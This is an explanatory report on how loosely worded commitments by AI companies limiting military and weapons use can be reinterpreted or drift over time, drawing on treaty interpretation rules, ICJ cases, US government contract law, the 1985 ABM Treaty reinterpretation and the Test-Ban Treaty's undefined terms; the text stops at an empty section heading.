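# How unclear wording in AI companies' weapons commitments is interpreted over time

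## What AI companies promise about weapons, and how unclear promises are read

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell their technology to armed forces, and most of the large ones have at some point set written limits on its military use. In 2018 Google published a list of weapons uses it would not pursue, and it deleted the list in 2025. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft have also set limits, some in rules for customers and some in contracts. In this report, a *weapons commitment* is any statement by which a company limits the use of its technology in weapons or war.

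Much of the wording in AI companies' weapons commitments is loose, and the meaning of a loose promise tends to shift after a company publishes it. There are no settled rules for reading such promises. Lawyers have rules for reading treaties and contracts, and have long argued over unclear ones. Those rules fit companies badly in some respects, but they provide terms for describing how the meaning of a vague text changes over time.

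### Six questions in seven words

Suppose a company writes on its website, "We will not supply AI for weapons." Anyone applying that sentence to an actual sale faces six questions.

- Whom does it bind? "We" may mean the parent company alone, or also its subsidiaries, its resellers and whoever buys the company later. A firm that licenses its model to a defence contractor can answer that the contractor is doing the supplying.
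- What counts as a weapon? A missile does. A drone that carries a camera this week and a grenade the next is harder, and so are software that ranks targets, code that disables a power station, and a program that schedules ammunition deliveries.
- How close to the harm must the AI be? Everything here hangs on the word "for". One reader will confine the pledge to software inside the munition. Another will follow the chain backwards from the strike to the officer who approved it, then to the list of targets on the officer's desk, then to the model that sorted the images behind the list.
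- Do customers' acts count? "Supply" describes the company's own conduct. If an army buys an ordinary chat assistant on an office licence and a planner uses it to draft a strike, the company has either broken its pledge or merely sold some office software.
- Does the meaning stay where it was when the company wrote the sentence? An author in 2018 probably had image recognition in mind. Models now write and run their own software for hours at a time.
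- Who decides? It could be the company, the customer, a court or nobody in particular. This matters more than the rest, because whoever decides can supply the other five answers.

Careful drafting could close most of these gaps. Drafters leave them open out of haste, because they did not foresee the case, or sometimes on purpose. Diplomats use the term *constructive ambiguity* for wording deliberately left unclear so that people who disagree can accept the same text. Within a company, researchers who refuse to build weapons and a sales team that wants defence customers can both accept a commitment about "AI for weapons" because each has its own idea of what the phrase covers. Their disagreement returns when the company is first offered an attractive contract.

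The promise can then change in several ways. The company can replace the text, which anyone who kept a copy will notice. It can announce a new reading of the same words, called a *reinterpretation*, for instance that "weapons" only ever meant the munition itself. The promise can also *drift*, which means that what it permits changes gradually through practice, exceptions or small edits. For example, a company might turn down a contract for targeting software in its first year, sell a tool that sorts drone footage in its third, and in its fifth sell the same tool to a unit that picks targets from the footage. Each step differs only slightly from the one before, and the company never announces a change of position.

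A promise can also change without the company doing anything. If a company promises, "We will supply AI only for uses that Pentagon policy allows", the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) can loosen that promise by revising its own policy. A clause like this is a *moving reference*, which means it refers to whatever version of a law or policy is in force at the time.

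### Principles, usage policies and contracts

How much unclear wording matters depends on where the commitment appears, because that determines who can change it and who can enforce it.

A company that puts the sentence in a public statement of principles has made a promise to everyone and to nobody in particular. The company wrote it alone and can rewrite or delete it alone. Employees can protest and journalists can compare versions, but an outsider ordinarily has no contract to sue on. (Regulators and investors sometimes have a way in, through the law on misleading statements.)

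A *usage policy* is the set of rules a company imposes on its customers. Customers accept the policy when they buy, so it has a second party. But its limits restrain the customer, and the company can enforce them, usually by cutting off service. The company can also waive the limits or, normally, rewrite the policy on its own. An army that wants to use a model for targeting has no reason to complain when the company relaxes its ban on targeting.

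A clause in a negotiated contract is the firmest of the three, since neither side can change it alone and either can take a breach to court. It is also the least visible, because military contracts are often secret in whole or part, so the people who might object to a loose clause may never read it. The two sides can also agree to loosen it at any time without asking the public, on whose behalf the company claimed to be acting.

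The categories overlap. A contract may require the customer to follow the company's usage policy, and the customer's obligations then depend on how the contract refers to that policy. "The usage policy attached to this contract" fixes the rules at signing. "The usage policy as updated from time to time" lets the company tighten or relax the customer's obligations mid-contract. A company that wants to keep some control has good reason to prefer the second wording, and a military buyer has good reason to resist it.

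### How lawyers read a treaty

Two articles of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out the standard method for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Context" here means the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and any related agreement or instrument that the parties made or accepted when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and any other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. A term is given a special meaning if it is established that the parties intended one.

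Drafting history carries less weight. Under Article 32, an interpreter may use the negotiating record and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm a reading. These sources can determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or produces a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable.

This method helps narrow the meaning of the invented pledge. If the company also welcomes cybersecurity contracts with armed forces on the same page, that context is evidence against reading "weapons" as "anything military". If the page opens with the principle that machines should never choose whom to kill, that purpose is evidence against limiting the pledge to software inside a bomb.

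The part of the method most relevant to drift is what the parties do after signing. The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts that works on clarifying international law, adopted thirteen conclusions on the subject with a long commentary. The conclusions are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). *Subsequent practice* in the strong sense is conduct in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning. The Commission treats it as an "authentic" means of interpretation because it is objective evidence of how the parties understand their text.

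The conditions are demanding. The parties must knowingly accept a shared understanding. One party's silence can count as acceptance, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction. Conduct carries more weight when it is clear, specific and repeated. Parties that only agree to suspend a treaty temporarily or adopt a practical arrangement have taken no position on what the treaty means.

Conduct by one party alone is weaker evidence, which an interpreter may consider as a supplementary means under Article 32. The International Law Commission puts it "on a quite different plane" from practice that embraces all the parties. Official statements, positions taken in litigation and domestic laws can all count as practice, but the practice must be in good faith. An honest mistake in applying a treaty still counts as applying it, but a manifest misapplication does not, so a state cannot use years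 of its own open violations as evidence of what the treaty permits.

Interpreting a text is also different from amending it. Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, parties amend a treaty by agreement, and the ordinary procedures for making treaties apply. Subsequent practice, in the Commission's conclusions, can narrow or widen the range of possible readings. The Commission presumes that parties intend such practice to interpret their treaty, not to amend it, and says that states have not generally recognised amendment by practice as possible. On this approach, a company that read "weapons" to exclude unarmed surveillance drones would be interpreting its promise, while one that read its promise to allow guided missiles because they were defensive would be writing a new one. Most of the interesting cases fall between these two examples, and the presumption doesn't settle them. It is mostly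 a reason to be suspicious of a "reading" that leaves nothing of the original words.

### Words whose meaning moves

In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, mainly had to decide whether a treaty term keeps its original meaning. Part of the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua runs along the bank of the San Juan River. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the water and Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio". A century and a half later, the two governments disagreed about whether this right allowed Costa Rican boats to carry tourists.

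Costa Rica and Nicaragua disagreed first about "objetos". Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would cover cargo only, and Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court sided with Costa Rica, mainly because the words that follow ("whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica") would make no sense in Nicaragua's version. It also noted that another article of the treaty used "objetos" in the abstract sense. A peace treaty that the same governments had signed in 1857, but never ratified, used the unambiguous "artículos de comercio", and the change of word a few months later suggested a change of meaning. Both governments had also written "for the purposes of commerce" in the English translations they sent to US President Grover Cleveland for an arbitration in 1887. The Court did not think this conclusive on its own, since both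 might have made the same mistake.

The meaning of "commerce" was still in dispute. Nicaragua argued that the word meant trade in goods in 1858, and that fidelity to the drafters required keeping that meaning. Costa Rica wanted a sense broad enough to include contact between villages and visits by public officials. The judges rejected both. Costa Rica's reading would have covered virtually all navigation on the river, so the treaty's drafters would have had no reason to specify a purpose.

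The Court ruled against Nicaragua on the meaning of "commerce". It accepted that interpretation aims at the parties' common intention when they made the treaty, which often means recovering a word's old sense. But it gave two reasons to depart from that sense. The parties' later practice may show a tacit agreement to move away from their original intent, or they may have intended from the start that a word's meaning should evolve, in which case following the evolution respects their original intention. As a general rule, the Court presumes such an intention where the parties used a generic term, knowing that its meaning was likely to change, in a treaty of very long or continuing duration. "Commerce" is generic and the 1858 treaty has no end date, so the Court applied the present meaning, which includes carrying passengers, including tourists, for a real fare. The right did not cover police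 boats.

The reasoning came from an earlier case about Greece and Turkey, in which the Court held that the phrase "territorial status" should follow "the law in force at any given time". This is almost a moving reference, except that the Court presumed it and nobody had written it down.

Bjorge (2011) pointed out in *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* that lawyers had associated evolving interpretation mostly with human rights treaties, and that the judgment clearly brought it into general international law. The Court's test may suit a pledge about weapons, since "weapons" is about as generic as "commerce" and most company principles have no expiry date. By that logic, the word would cover kinds of weapon that nobody had built when the company wrote the pledge. But an evolving meaning can also loosen a pledge. If armed forces and manufacturers come to call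 a system "decision support", its makers will say that the ordinary meaning of "weapon" no longer covers it.

The International Court of Justice also refused to read Costa Rica's right narrowly merely because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty, and interpreted the treaty clause like any other. The Court had earlier started from a narrow reading when a state limited itself through a promise made on its own.

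### Promises with one author

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific from 1966, mostly at Mururoa atoll. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973. The Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory. France did not take part in the proceedings and carried out two more series of tests. Meanwhile, French officials began to talk as if the tests were ending.

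The wording of France's statements varied. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. A French embassy note to New Zealand said the coming tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make them the last. In October he said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when someone pointed out that he had left out the embassy's qualifier, he confirmed that he had.

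Australia's attorney-general concluded that the French statements fell well short of a firm undertaking, and Australia argued that moving tests underground did not amount to a promise never to test in the atmosphere again. The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed. It held that a state's public declaration, whether written or spoken, can legally bind that state if it intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts the declaration or gives anything in return. Taking the French statements as a whole, and relying above all on the president's, the court found a legal obligation. It also found that France had dropped the qualifier about the normal course of events and had not reserved "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

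In the same judgment, the Court said that statements by which a state limits its own freedom should be interpreted restrictively. It is not clear that the judges followed this rule, since they found a firmer promise in the French statements than Australia did, even though Australia was the party that wanted the promise. One possible explanation is that finding France obliged to stop ended the dispute, so the Court never had to rule on whether the tests had been legal. *Word Made Law*, a comment on the two cases, observes that the Court chose not to confront that issue, and that the nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. The judgment is good authority that a one-sided promise can be binding, but it is a less reliable guide to interpreting one.

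The International Law Commission (2006) later drew ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations by states from this and other episodes. Under these principles, a declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific and it comes from someone with authority to commit the state, such as a head of government or a foreign minister. If its scope is in doubt, an interpreter reads it narrowly, giving weight first to the text and then to the context. A state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

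"We will not supply AI for weapons" would do poorly under these principles even if a state had made the promise. It is public, but its terms are vague, and an interpreter who resolved every doubt restrictively would read it as covering little more than software inside the munition.

### Reading a contract with the US government

When a commitment is part of a deal with the Pentagon, American contract law applies. *Playing Your Cards at Interpreting Federal Government Contracts*, an article by the law firm Wilmer & Lee, quotes the Supreme Court's rule that federal law alone governs the rights and obligations of the United States under its contracts.

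The Department of Justice's *Ambiguities*, drawing on case law, defines a term as ambiguous when more than one meaning is reasonably consistent with the contract language. Courts generally read such a term against the party that drafted it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. In government contracts, the drafter is usually the government. There is a large exception for "patent" ambiguities, which are so glaring that a reasonable contractor would notice them. The contractor must raise these before bidding. If it doesn't, and the government turns out to read the term differently, the contractor cannot recover its added costs, according to Blank Rome's *New Federal Circuit Guidance Regarding Patent and Latent Ambiguities*.

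Two disputes between the US Navy and National Steel and Shipbuilding Company show how much the outcome can depend on whether an ambiguity is obvious. One contract protected the Navy's interest if a dry-docking fell through "even though there may be a cost impact", but did not make clear which side would bear the cost. According to PubKGroup, which reports on government contracts, a board of contract appeals found this ambiguous but not glaringly so, and read it against the Navy. The other was a fixed-price contract that required the shipyard to reserve labour and material for extra work. PubKGroup's *Appeal of General Dynamics* recounts that the board thought the ambiguity so obvious that the company should have asked about it, and the company lost. The board also objected that the shipyard's reading would have made the clause superfluous, the same argument that defeated Costa Rica's broad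 reading of "commerce".

These disputes were about who pays for shipyard work, not how an army may use software, but the same reasoning can work against AI companies. If the Pentagon drafts a clause permitting "any lawful use", ambiguity in it should be read against the Pentagon. If the contract instead adopts the company's own usage policy, ambiguity about "weapons" should be read against the company, in favour of a customer who wants to build one. In either case, a company that signs a limit it knows is very vague may not get the benefit of the doubt. The rule also carries less weight when both sides negotiated the wording, as they probably did with a clause this sensitive.

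American courts also look at how the parties behaved under the contract before the dispute. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute, gives great weight to repeated performance by one party that the other accepts without objection, provided the other knew about the performance and had an opportunity to object. This resembles the treaty rule on silence. The condition matters for military AI because a company whose model runs on a classified network may see little of what officers do with it, in which case its failure to protest proves nothing about what it agreed to. But if its engineers do see the uses and the company says nothing for two years, it will struggle to argue later that the contract forbade them.

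### Where the comparison with companies fails

Most of the treaty rules assume at least two parties. Subsequent practice matters because it shows that the parties agree, and amendment requires consent so that one side cannot release itself. A pledge on a company's website often has no second party, so an interpreter has no agreement to look for and the company can edit the page without anyone's consent.

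When one state stretches a treaty by its conduct, the other parties can object, and their objection preserves the original reading. By the Commission's standards, the stretching state's practice is then weak evidence of what the treaty means. When a company stretches its own pledge, there is no other party's practice to weigh against its own. Critics may protest, but they are not parties, and the company can present each new sale as an example of what it had always meant.

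Unilateral declarations are a closer parallel, since France also had no counterparty, but the rules on them apply to states. The International Law Commission treats reliance by others as one reason a state may not freely withdraw its declaration. People rely on company pledges too: engineers take jobs because of them, and customers and investors choose one firm over another. Yet a company can delete a pledge at any time, and nobody can require it to give a reason unless another body of law applies, such as the rules against deceiving consumers or shareholders.

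Contracts have a second party, but it is usually the military customer, the side that the limit restrains. If the company stops insisting on the limit, the customer will not complain, and its silence will count as agreement.

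## The 1985 reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, kept the United States and the Soviet Union almost defenceless against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Each government relied on being able to retaliate after an attack, and a race to build defences could have led both to build more missiles. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two sites with systems for shooting down these missiles in flight, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The US Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 (Koplow 1989, *Constitutional Bait and Switch*).

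In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for technology that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), included plans for lasers and other new weapons, some in orbit. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, disclosed on a Sunday morning television programme that the administration no longer thought the ABM Treaty prohibited developing and testing such weapons. The treaty's text had not changed. Biden and Ritch (1989), in *The Treaty Power*, recall that the announcement astonished much of the Senate and the legal profession. Neither is a neutral witness, since Joseph Biden was one of the senators who fought the new reading and John Ritch worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

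Abraham Sofaer, who had just become the State Department's Legal Adviser, developed the new reading. He published his case in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986. In the same issue, Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the US Air Force, argued against it.

### Three provisions and a laser in orbit

Whether the treaty would have forbidden the United States from putting a laser into orbit and firing it at a dummy warhead depends on three provisions. The first two are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*.

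Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

In Article V, each country promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. Each could still develop fixed, land-based systems, test them at agreed ranges and deploy them only at the permitted sites.

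The third provision is Agreed Statement D, one of seven side statements that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) gives the text. Statement D covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone creates such systems in the future, specific limits on them are "subject to discussion" in the treaty's standing commission and to agreement under its amendment procedure. Short summaries tend to omit the requirement for agreement. The one by NTI, a nonprofit security organisation, mentions only a duty to discuss.

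Because the laser is in orbit, Article V forbids testing it if it is an "ABM system or component". A laser is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar, so whether the ban applies depends on whether Article II defines ABM systems by their function or by the components they had in 1972.

### The narrow reading

The narrow, or traditional, reading defines an ABM system by its function, as any system that counters strategic missiles in flight. It takes "currently" to mean that the listed components are those of 1972. On this reading, Article V bans developing, testing or deploying any space-based ABM system, whatever technology it uses. "Narrow" refers to the range of activities the treaty permits.

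Agreed Statement D still has a purpose on this reading. Article V doesn't cover a fixed, ground-based laser at a test range, so either country could develop and test one. The statement makes clear that neither could deploy such a laser without first amending the treaty.

Two details of the wording favour this reading. Agreed Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems", the term defined in Article II. Its stated aim is also to ensure that the parties keep their obligation not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows, which makes more sense if Article III already covered future systems.

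The narrow reading also fits the treaty's purpose. Biden and Ritch explain that a country that had finished testing a defence might deploy it nationwide quickly and perhaps in secret, so the negotiators wanted a barrier at an earlier stage.

### The broad reading

Sofaer and his allies read Article II as limiting the definition of an ABM system to interceptors, launchers and radars. On this reading, Article V forbids only mobile or orbiting versions of those components, and only Agreed Statement D covers newer technology. That statement restricts deployment but not development or testing, so the orbiting laser test would be legal.

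The best argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one makes Agreed Statement D redundant. If "ABM systems" already includes future technologies, Article III already bans deploying them, because its exceptions cover only interceptors, launchers and radars. The same kind of objection helped defeat the shipyard's reading of its Navy contract. Eugene Rostow, who had been Reagan's director of arms control, makes this argument about the treaty in *The Reinterpretation Debate and Constitutional Law* (Rostow, 1989). The Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also made it, in a study whose findings Senator Mitch McConnell put into the Congressional Record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (McConnell, 1987). The staff added that Article V bans devices for rapidly reloading launchers but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. To them, this suggested that the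 drafters had only missiles in mind.

The argument from Article V is weak, because the reloading clause is about launchers while the ban on space-based systems covers "ABM systems or components" generally. The argument from redundancy is stronger, but other agreed statements weaken it. Agreed Statement E records that Article V "includes" a ban on interceptors with several independently guided warheads, and Agreed Statement G does something similar for the article on transfers to other countries. The negotiators evidently used side statements to spell out what they thought the text already covered. The narrow reading looks better on the wording alone, but the broad one was not frivolous.

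The Republican staff also argued that a treaty should be read permissively when a strict reading would limit a state's right to defend itself. The International Court of Justice later rejected a similar argument in the San Juan River case. The staff's rule would also apply to every arms control treaty, because all of them limit what a state may do to defend itself.

### What the negotiators left behind

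The drafting history mattered more in Washington than the Vienna Convention's rules would suggest, because Sofaer presented it as his discovery. Biden and Ritch describe this "negotiating record" as hundreds of pages of classified American memoranda that were confusing and had uncertain legal status.

According to Rostow, the American delegation wanted the treaty to cover all missile defences, but the Soviet delegation refused, saying repeatedly that nobody could legislate about weapons whose potential neither side knew. He cites the recollections of Henry Kissinger, Alexander Haig and Paul Nitze, and adds that the Soviet side rejected American drafts that would have written the narrow reading into the text. The Republican staff found that the Soviet delegation had accepted the words "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured it that limits on future systems would be settled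 elsewhere, and that it had repeatedly kept such limits out of Article V.

Senator Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat and the Senate's leading authority on defence, studied the same memoranda and reached the opposite conclusion in the spring of 1987. Biden and Ritch report that his study refuted the claim that American negotiators had failed to get Soviet agreement to the traditional reading. Raymond Garthoff, who had served on the US delegation, came to the same conclusion as Nunn in a book published that year.

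Both governments allowed one exchange about mobile systems to become public. In 1971 the American delegation told the Soviet delegation that a ban on developing such systems would rule out launchers and radars "which were not permanent fixed types". The following April the Soviet delegation replied that there was "a general common understanding on this matter". This settles the question for launchers and radars, but not for orbiting lasers, which are neither.

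After spending six hours with the classified record, Senator Pete Wilson, a Republican, theorized that the American negotiators had tried and failed to get the narrow reading, and that officials had then told the Senate they had succeeded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Nunn responded that if this were true there would be "a first-class royal mess". An article in The New York Review of Books explained that if the president agreed to one treaty with Moscow and the Senate approved another, there may have been no joint act capable of binding the United States.

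### What the Senate heard, and what the governments did

Sofaer at first claimed that testimony from Nixon's officials at the public hearings of 1972 supported the broad reading. But Melvin Laird, the defence secretary at the time, had told the Senate Armed Services Committee in a written answer that the treaty allowed work on lasers for fixed, land-based systems and prohibited developing, testing or deploying space-based ones. Sofaer withdrew the claim, saying that "young lawyers" on his staff had done the research and that he had not reviewed the material personally. When Biden pressed him at a hearing in 1987, he replied that "mistakes like this do happen". From then on he argued that the hearings were merely ambiguous.

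The Republican staff defended a version of his first claim, finding no statement by the president, the secretary of state or the chief negotiator that explicitly confined work on future systems to fixed, land-based ones. That finding depends on leaving out the secretary of defence. Rostow made a better point, that Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson had warned the senators that Soviet views on these subjects might not match American ones.

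Practice in the thirteen years before 1985 is harder to judge because accounts of it conflict. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* reported Nunn's position that every administration since 1972 had followed the narrow reading. Rostow called this a myth and said that the narrow reading first appeared officially in 1979. He also quoted John Rhinelander, the delegation's former legal adviser, who told a meeting of international lawyers in 1973 that the treaty banned deploying future systems "but not the development and testing" of them.

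Rhinelander's remark is less damaging to the narrow reading than it looks, because it is also accurate on that reading for a laser fixed to the ground, and he did not mention space-based systems. Neither country tested an orbiting laser in those years, but this is weak evidence because neither had one to test. The arms control impact statements that the executive sent to Congress each year, which Biden and Ritch cite, are better evidence. Those for fiscal years 1980 to 1984 set out the narrow reading plainly, and some came from Reagan's own administration. Rostow's date of 1979 is consistent with the start of that series, but Laird gave his answer seven years earlier.

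The Soviet government's understanding of the treaty is also in dispute. The Republican staff wrote that Moscow had always considered itself free to conduct such testing and adopted the narrow reading only in March 1985, to hinder SDI. After McFarlane's announcement, the chief of the Soviet General Staff called the American position a "deliberate deceit" in *Pravda*. Whatever Moscow had believed in 1972, by late 1985 it publicly insisted on the narrow reading, so the Reagan administration could not claim that both parties had come to agree on the broad one.

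The Republican staff conceded that under their looser reading, the Soviet Union might also claim a right to deploy new kinds of fixed, land-based defence after discussion and notice, without American consent.

### The commission for unclear cases

Article XIII of the treaty set up a forum for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments would consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They could also consider proposals for amendments there. The Commission had no judge and could not impose an answer, so it could settle a question only when both governments agreed.

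Koplow recounts a dispute over loose wording in the SALT I Interim Agreement, which was signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty. The agreement barred new launchers for "heavy" missiles but did not define the word. The United States wrote its own definition, which covered any missile significantly bigger than the largest light one then in service. The Soviet delegation rejected it, and the Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was bigger than any previous light missile and smaller than any previous heavy one. Members of Congress were furious, because Nixon's officials had given them the impression that the definition would hold.

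The United States took the complaint to the Commission but eventually had to concede that the SS-19 broke no rule, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile. The next round of arms talks produced a treaty with an agreed definition, which classed the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile, but that treaty never entered into force.

The missile dispute showed the risk of treating one side's interpretation as part of the agreement. That risk applied equally to Sofaer and to the senators who relied on what American officials had told them in 1972. The introductory history that the Federation of American Scientists publishes with the treaty describes the Commission as a success because, in every case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the concern. The Republican staff would not have accepted that, as they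 thought Soviet violations were serious enough to justify ending the treaty. Whatever the Commission's record, the Reagan administration announced its new reading of the ABM Treaty on television.

### Whether a president may change his country's mind

Once the 1972 hearings turned out to be evidence against his interpretation, Sofaer relied more on the legal claim that a president interpreting a treaty may disregard much of what the executive branch told the Senate to win its approval. His opponents called this the Sofaer Doctrine.

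Rostow defended the president's power to reinterpret the treaty. He argued that presidents interpret treaties whenever they apply them to new facts, and have done so since 1793, when George Washington declared neutrality in France's war with Britain despite a treaty of alliance with France. He also argued that senators vote for many reasons, so nobody can tell which remark in a hearing persuaded them. In his view, Congress can pass a law if it dislikes a reading, though the president may veto it. He added that a treaty is a contract between states, so American disputes about testimony do not bind the other party.

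Koplow accepted that presidents interpret treaties, but argued that once a meaning has become entrenched through the joint action of president and Senate, neither can change it alone. Alton Frye wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the doctrine would give future administrations an incentive to tell senators whatever they wanted to hear and choose a more convenient reading after the vote.

Rostow is right that no rule can fix the meaning of a text against every new fact, but the orbiting laser had been foreseen. The negotiators had discussed future technologies, and the executive had answered senators' questions about lasers.

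### How the new reading failed

The administration began to retreat within days. After objections from Congress and allied governments, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that it considered the broad reading legally justified but would keep running SDI under the narrow one. In May 1987 Sofaer delivered a further legal study and described his job as telling the president "the scope of his discretion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. He promised that Reagan would consult Congress and NATO before any test that needed the broad reading.

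Pressure to use the broad reading still grew. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, argued for it on behalf of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and noted that some SDI experiments had gone better than expected. In May, Antonia Handler Chayes wrote in *Constitutional drama. Washington's wrangle over the meaning of the ABM Treaty* (1987) that the defence secretary was pressing for early experiments that only the broad reading allowed. She suggested that Congress could use its control of spending.

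In Congress, Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin attached an amendment to the defence authorisation bill that blocked any SDI test the narrow reading would forbid. Congress did not have to settle which reading of the 1972 treaty was correct. The amendment was probably the most effective move in the dispute, because it left the broad reading with no practical use.

The constitutional claim took longer to settle. In September 1987 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed a resolution that only the traditional reading was valid, and in its report called the reinterpretation "the most flagrant abuse of the Constitution's treaty power in 200 years". The resolution never reached the Senate floor, but the administration needed the Senate's consent to the INF Treaty, a new treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Nunn wrote to Reagan that he would demand the complete negotiating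 record unless the administration backed away from the Sofaer Doctrine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty*. The Senate went on to request an enormous compilation, which probably no senator ever read, according to a recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2012).

In May 1988 the Senate consented to the INF Treaty on a condition, drafted by Biden, that the United States interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent. The condition based that shared understanding first on the text and the Senate's resolution, and then on the executive's authoritative statements to the Senate about what the text meant. A president could adopt a different reading only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or if Congress passed a statute. Where the president and the Senate had reached no shared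 understanding, ordinary US law would apply, so the condition offered no special protection against a gap that nobody had noticed or wanted to discuss. It also applied only to the INF Treaty, though Biden and Ritch regarded it as a decisive repudiation of the doctrine.

Sofaer's reading remained the government's formal legal position until 1993, when Bill Clinton's administration told Congress that the narrow reading was correct. The next attempt to adjust the ABM Treaty followed the treaty's own procedures. After many sessions in the Commission, the governments signed agreements in September 1997 on which shorter-range defences fell outside the treaty and which former Soviet states had inherited it. In *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), the Congressional Research Service expected the Senate to vote on the agreements as amendments, but they never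 took effect.

President George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence that neither reading allowed the United States to deploy. Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

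## Terms left undefined on purpose: nuclear tests and tear gas

The ABM Treaty contained a definition that officials later disputed, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does not define the explosions it bans. In Article I, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

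A large bomb test is clearly a nuclear explosion, but very small tests are harder to classify. Weapons laboratories study how a warhead behaves by squeezing plutonium with ordinary explosives. The experiment is *subcritical* if the chain reaction cannot sustain itself, and *hydronuclear* if it sustains itself for an instant and releases a little nuclear energy. The energy released, or *yield*, is stated as the amount of TNT that would release as much, and for a hydronuclear experiment this can be a kilogram or two. How much weapons work the treaty stops depends on whether a hydronuclear experiment counts as a "nuclear explosion".

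### Five nuclear powers and their numbers

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), France, Russia, Britain and the United States all tried to keep a definition of a nuclear test out of the text. They wanted some ambiguity so that they could continue small tests for the "safety and reliability" of their weapons. In closed meetings with China, they bargained over how small these tests had to be, and each eventually gave up the limit it had proposed.

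| Country | Yield it wanted to keep legal | When it accepted zero |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg of TNT | August 1995 |
| Britain | about 45 kg | September 1995 |
| Russia | up to 10 tonnes | May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes | August 1995 |
| China | gave no figure; others expected about 500 tonnes | March 1996 |

The American figure came from a safety standard, which required that a warhead struck sharply have less than a one-in-a-million chance of yielding more than the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of TNT. The Clinton administration told the conference that it wanted a comprehensive ban with no threshold, but it counted yields up to 1.8 kilograms as zero.

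China publicly asked for a text with "no loopholes or ambiguities which will give rise to different interpretations". It feared that the more advanced powers would use any loophole to improve their weapons. It also wanted an exemption of its own, for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and it carried out two tests a year during the talks. The phrase "or any other nuclear explosion" eventually ruled out that exemption.

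Defining the term was harder than China suggested. In June 1995 India proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material. Australian, British and German diplomats derided the draft, which would have banned the laser-fusion experiments India wanted to pursue and allowed the peaceful explosions India said it opposed. In *Article I*, its official commentary on the clause, the US government said it had decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and probably "problematic". A definition based on energy release might have covered reactors and laboratory work, and a numerical one would have reopened negotiations over yields.

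### The same words with a new meaning

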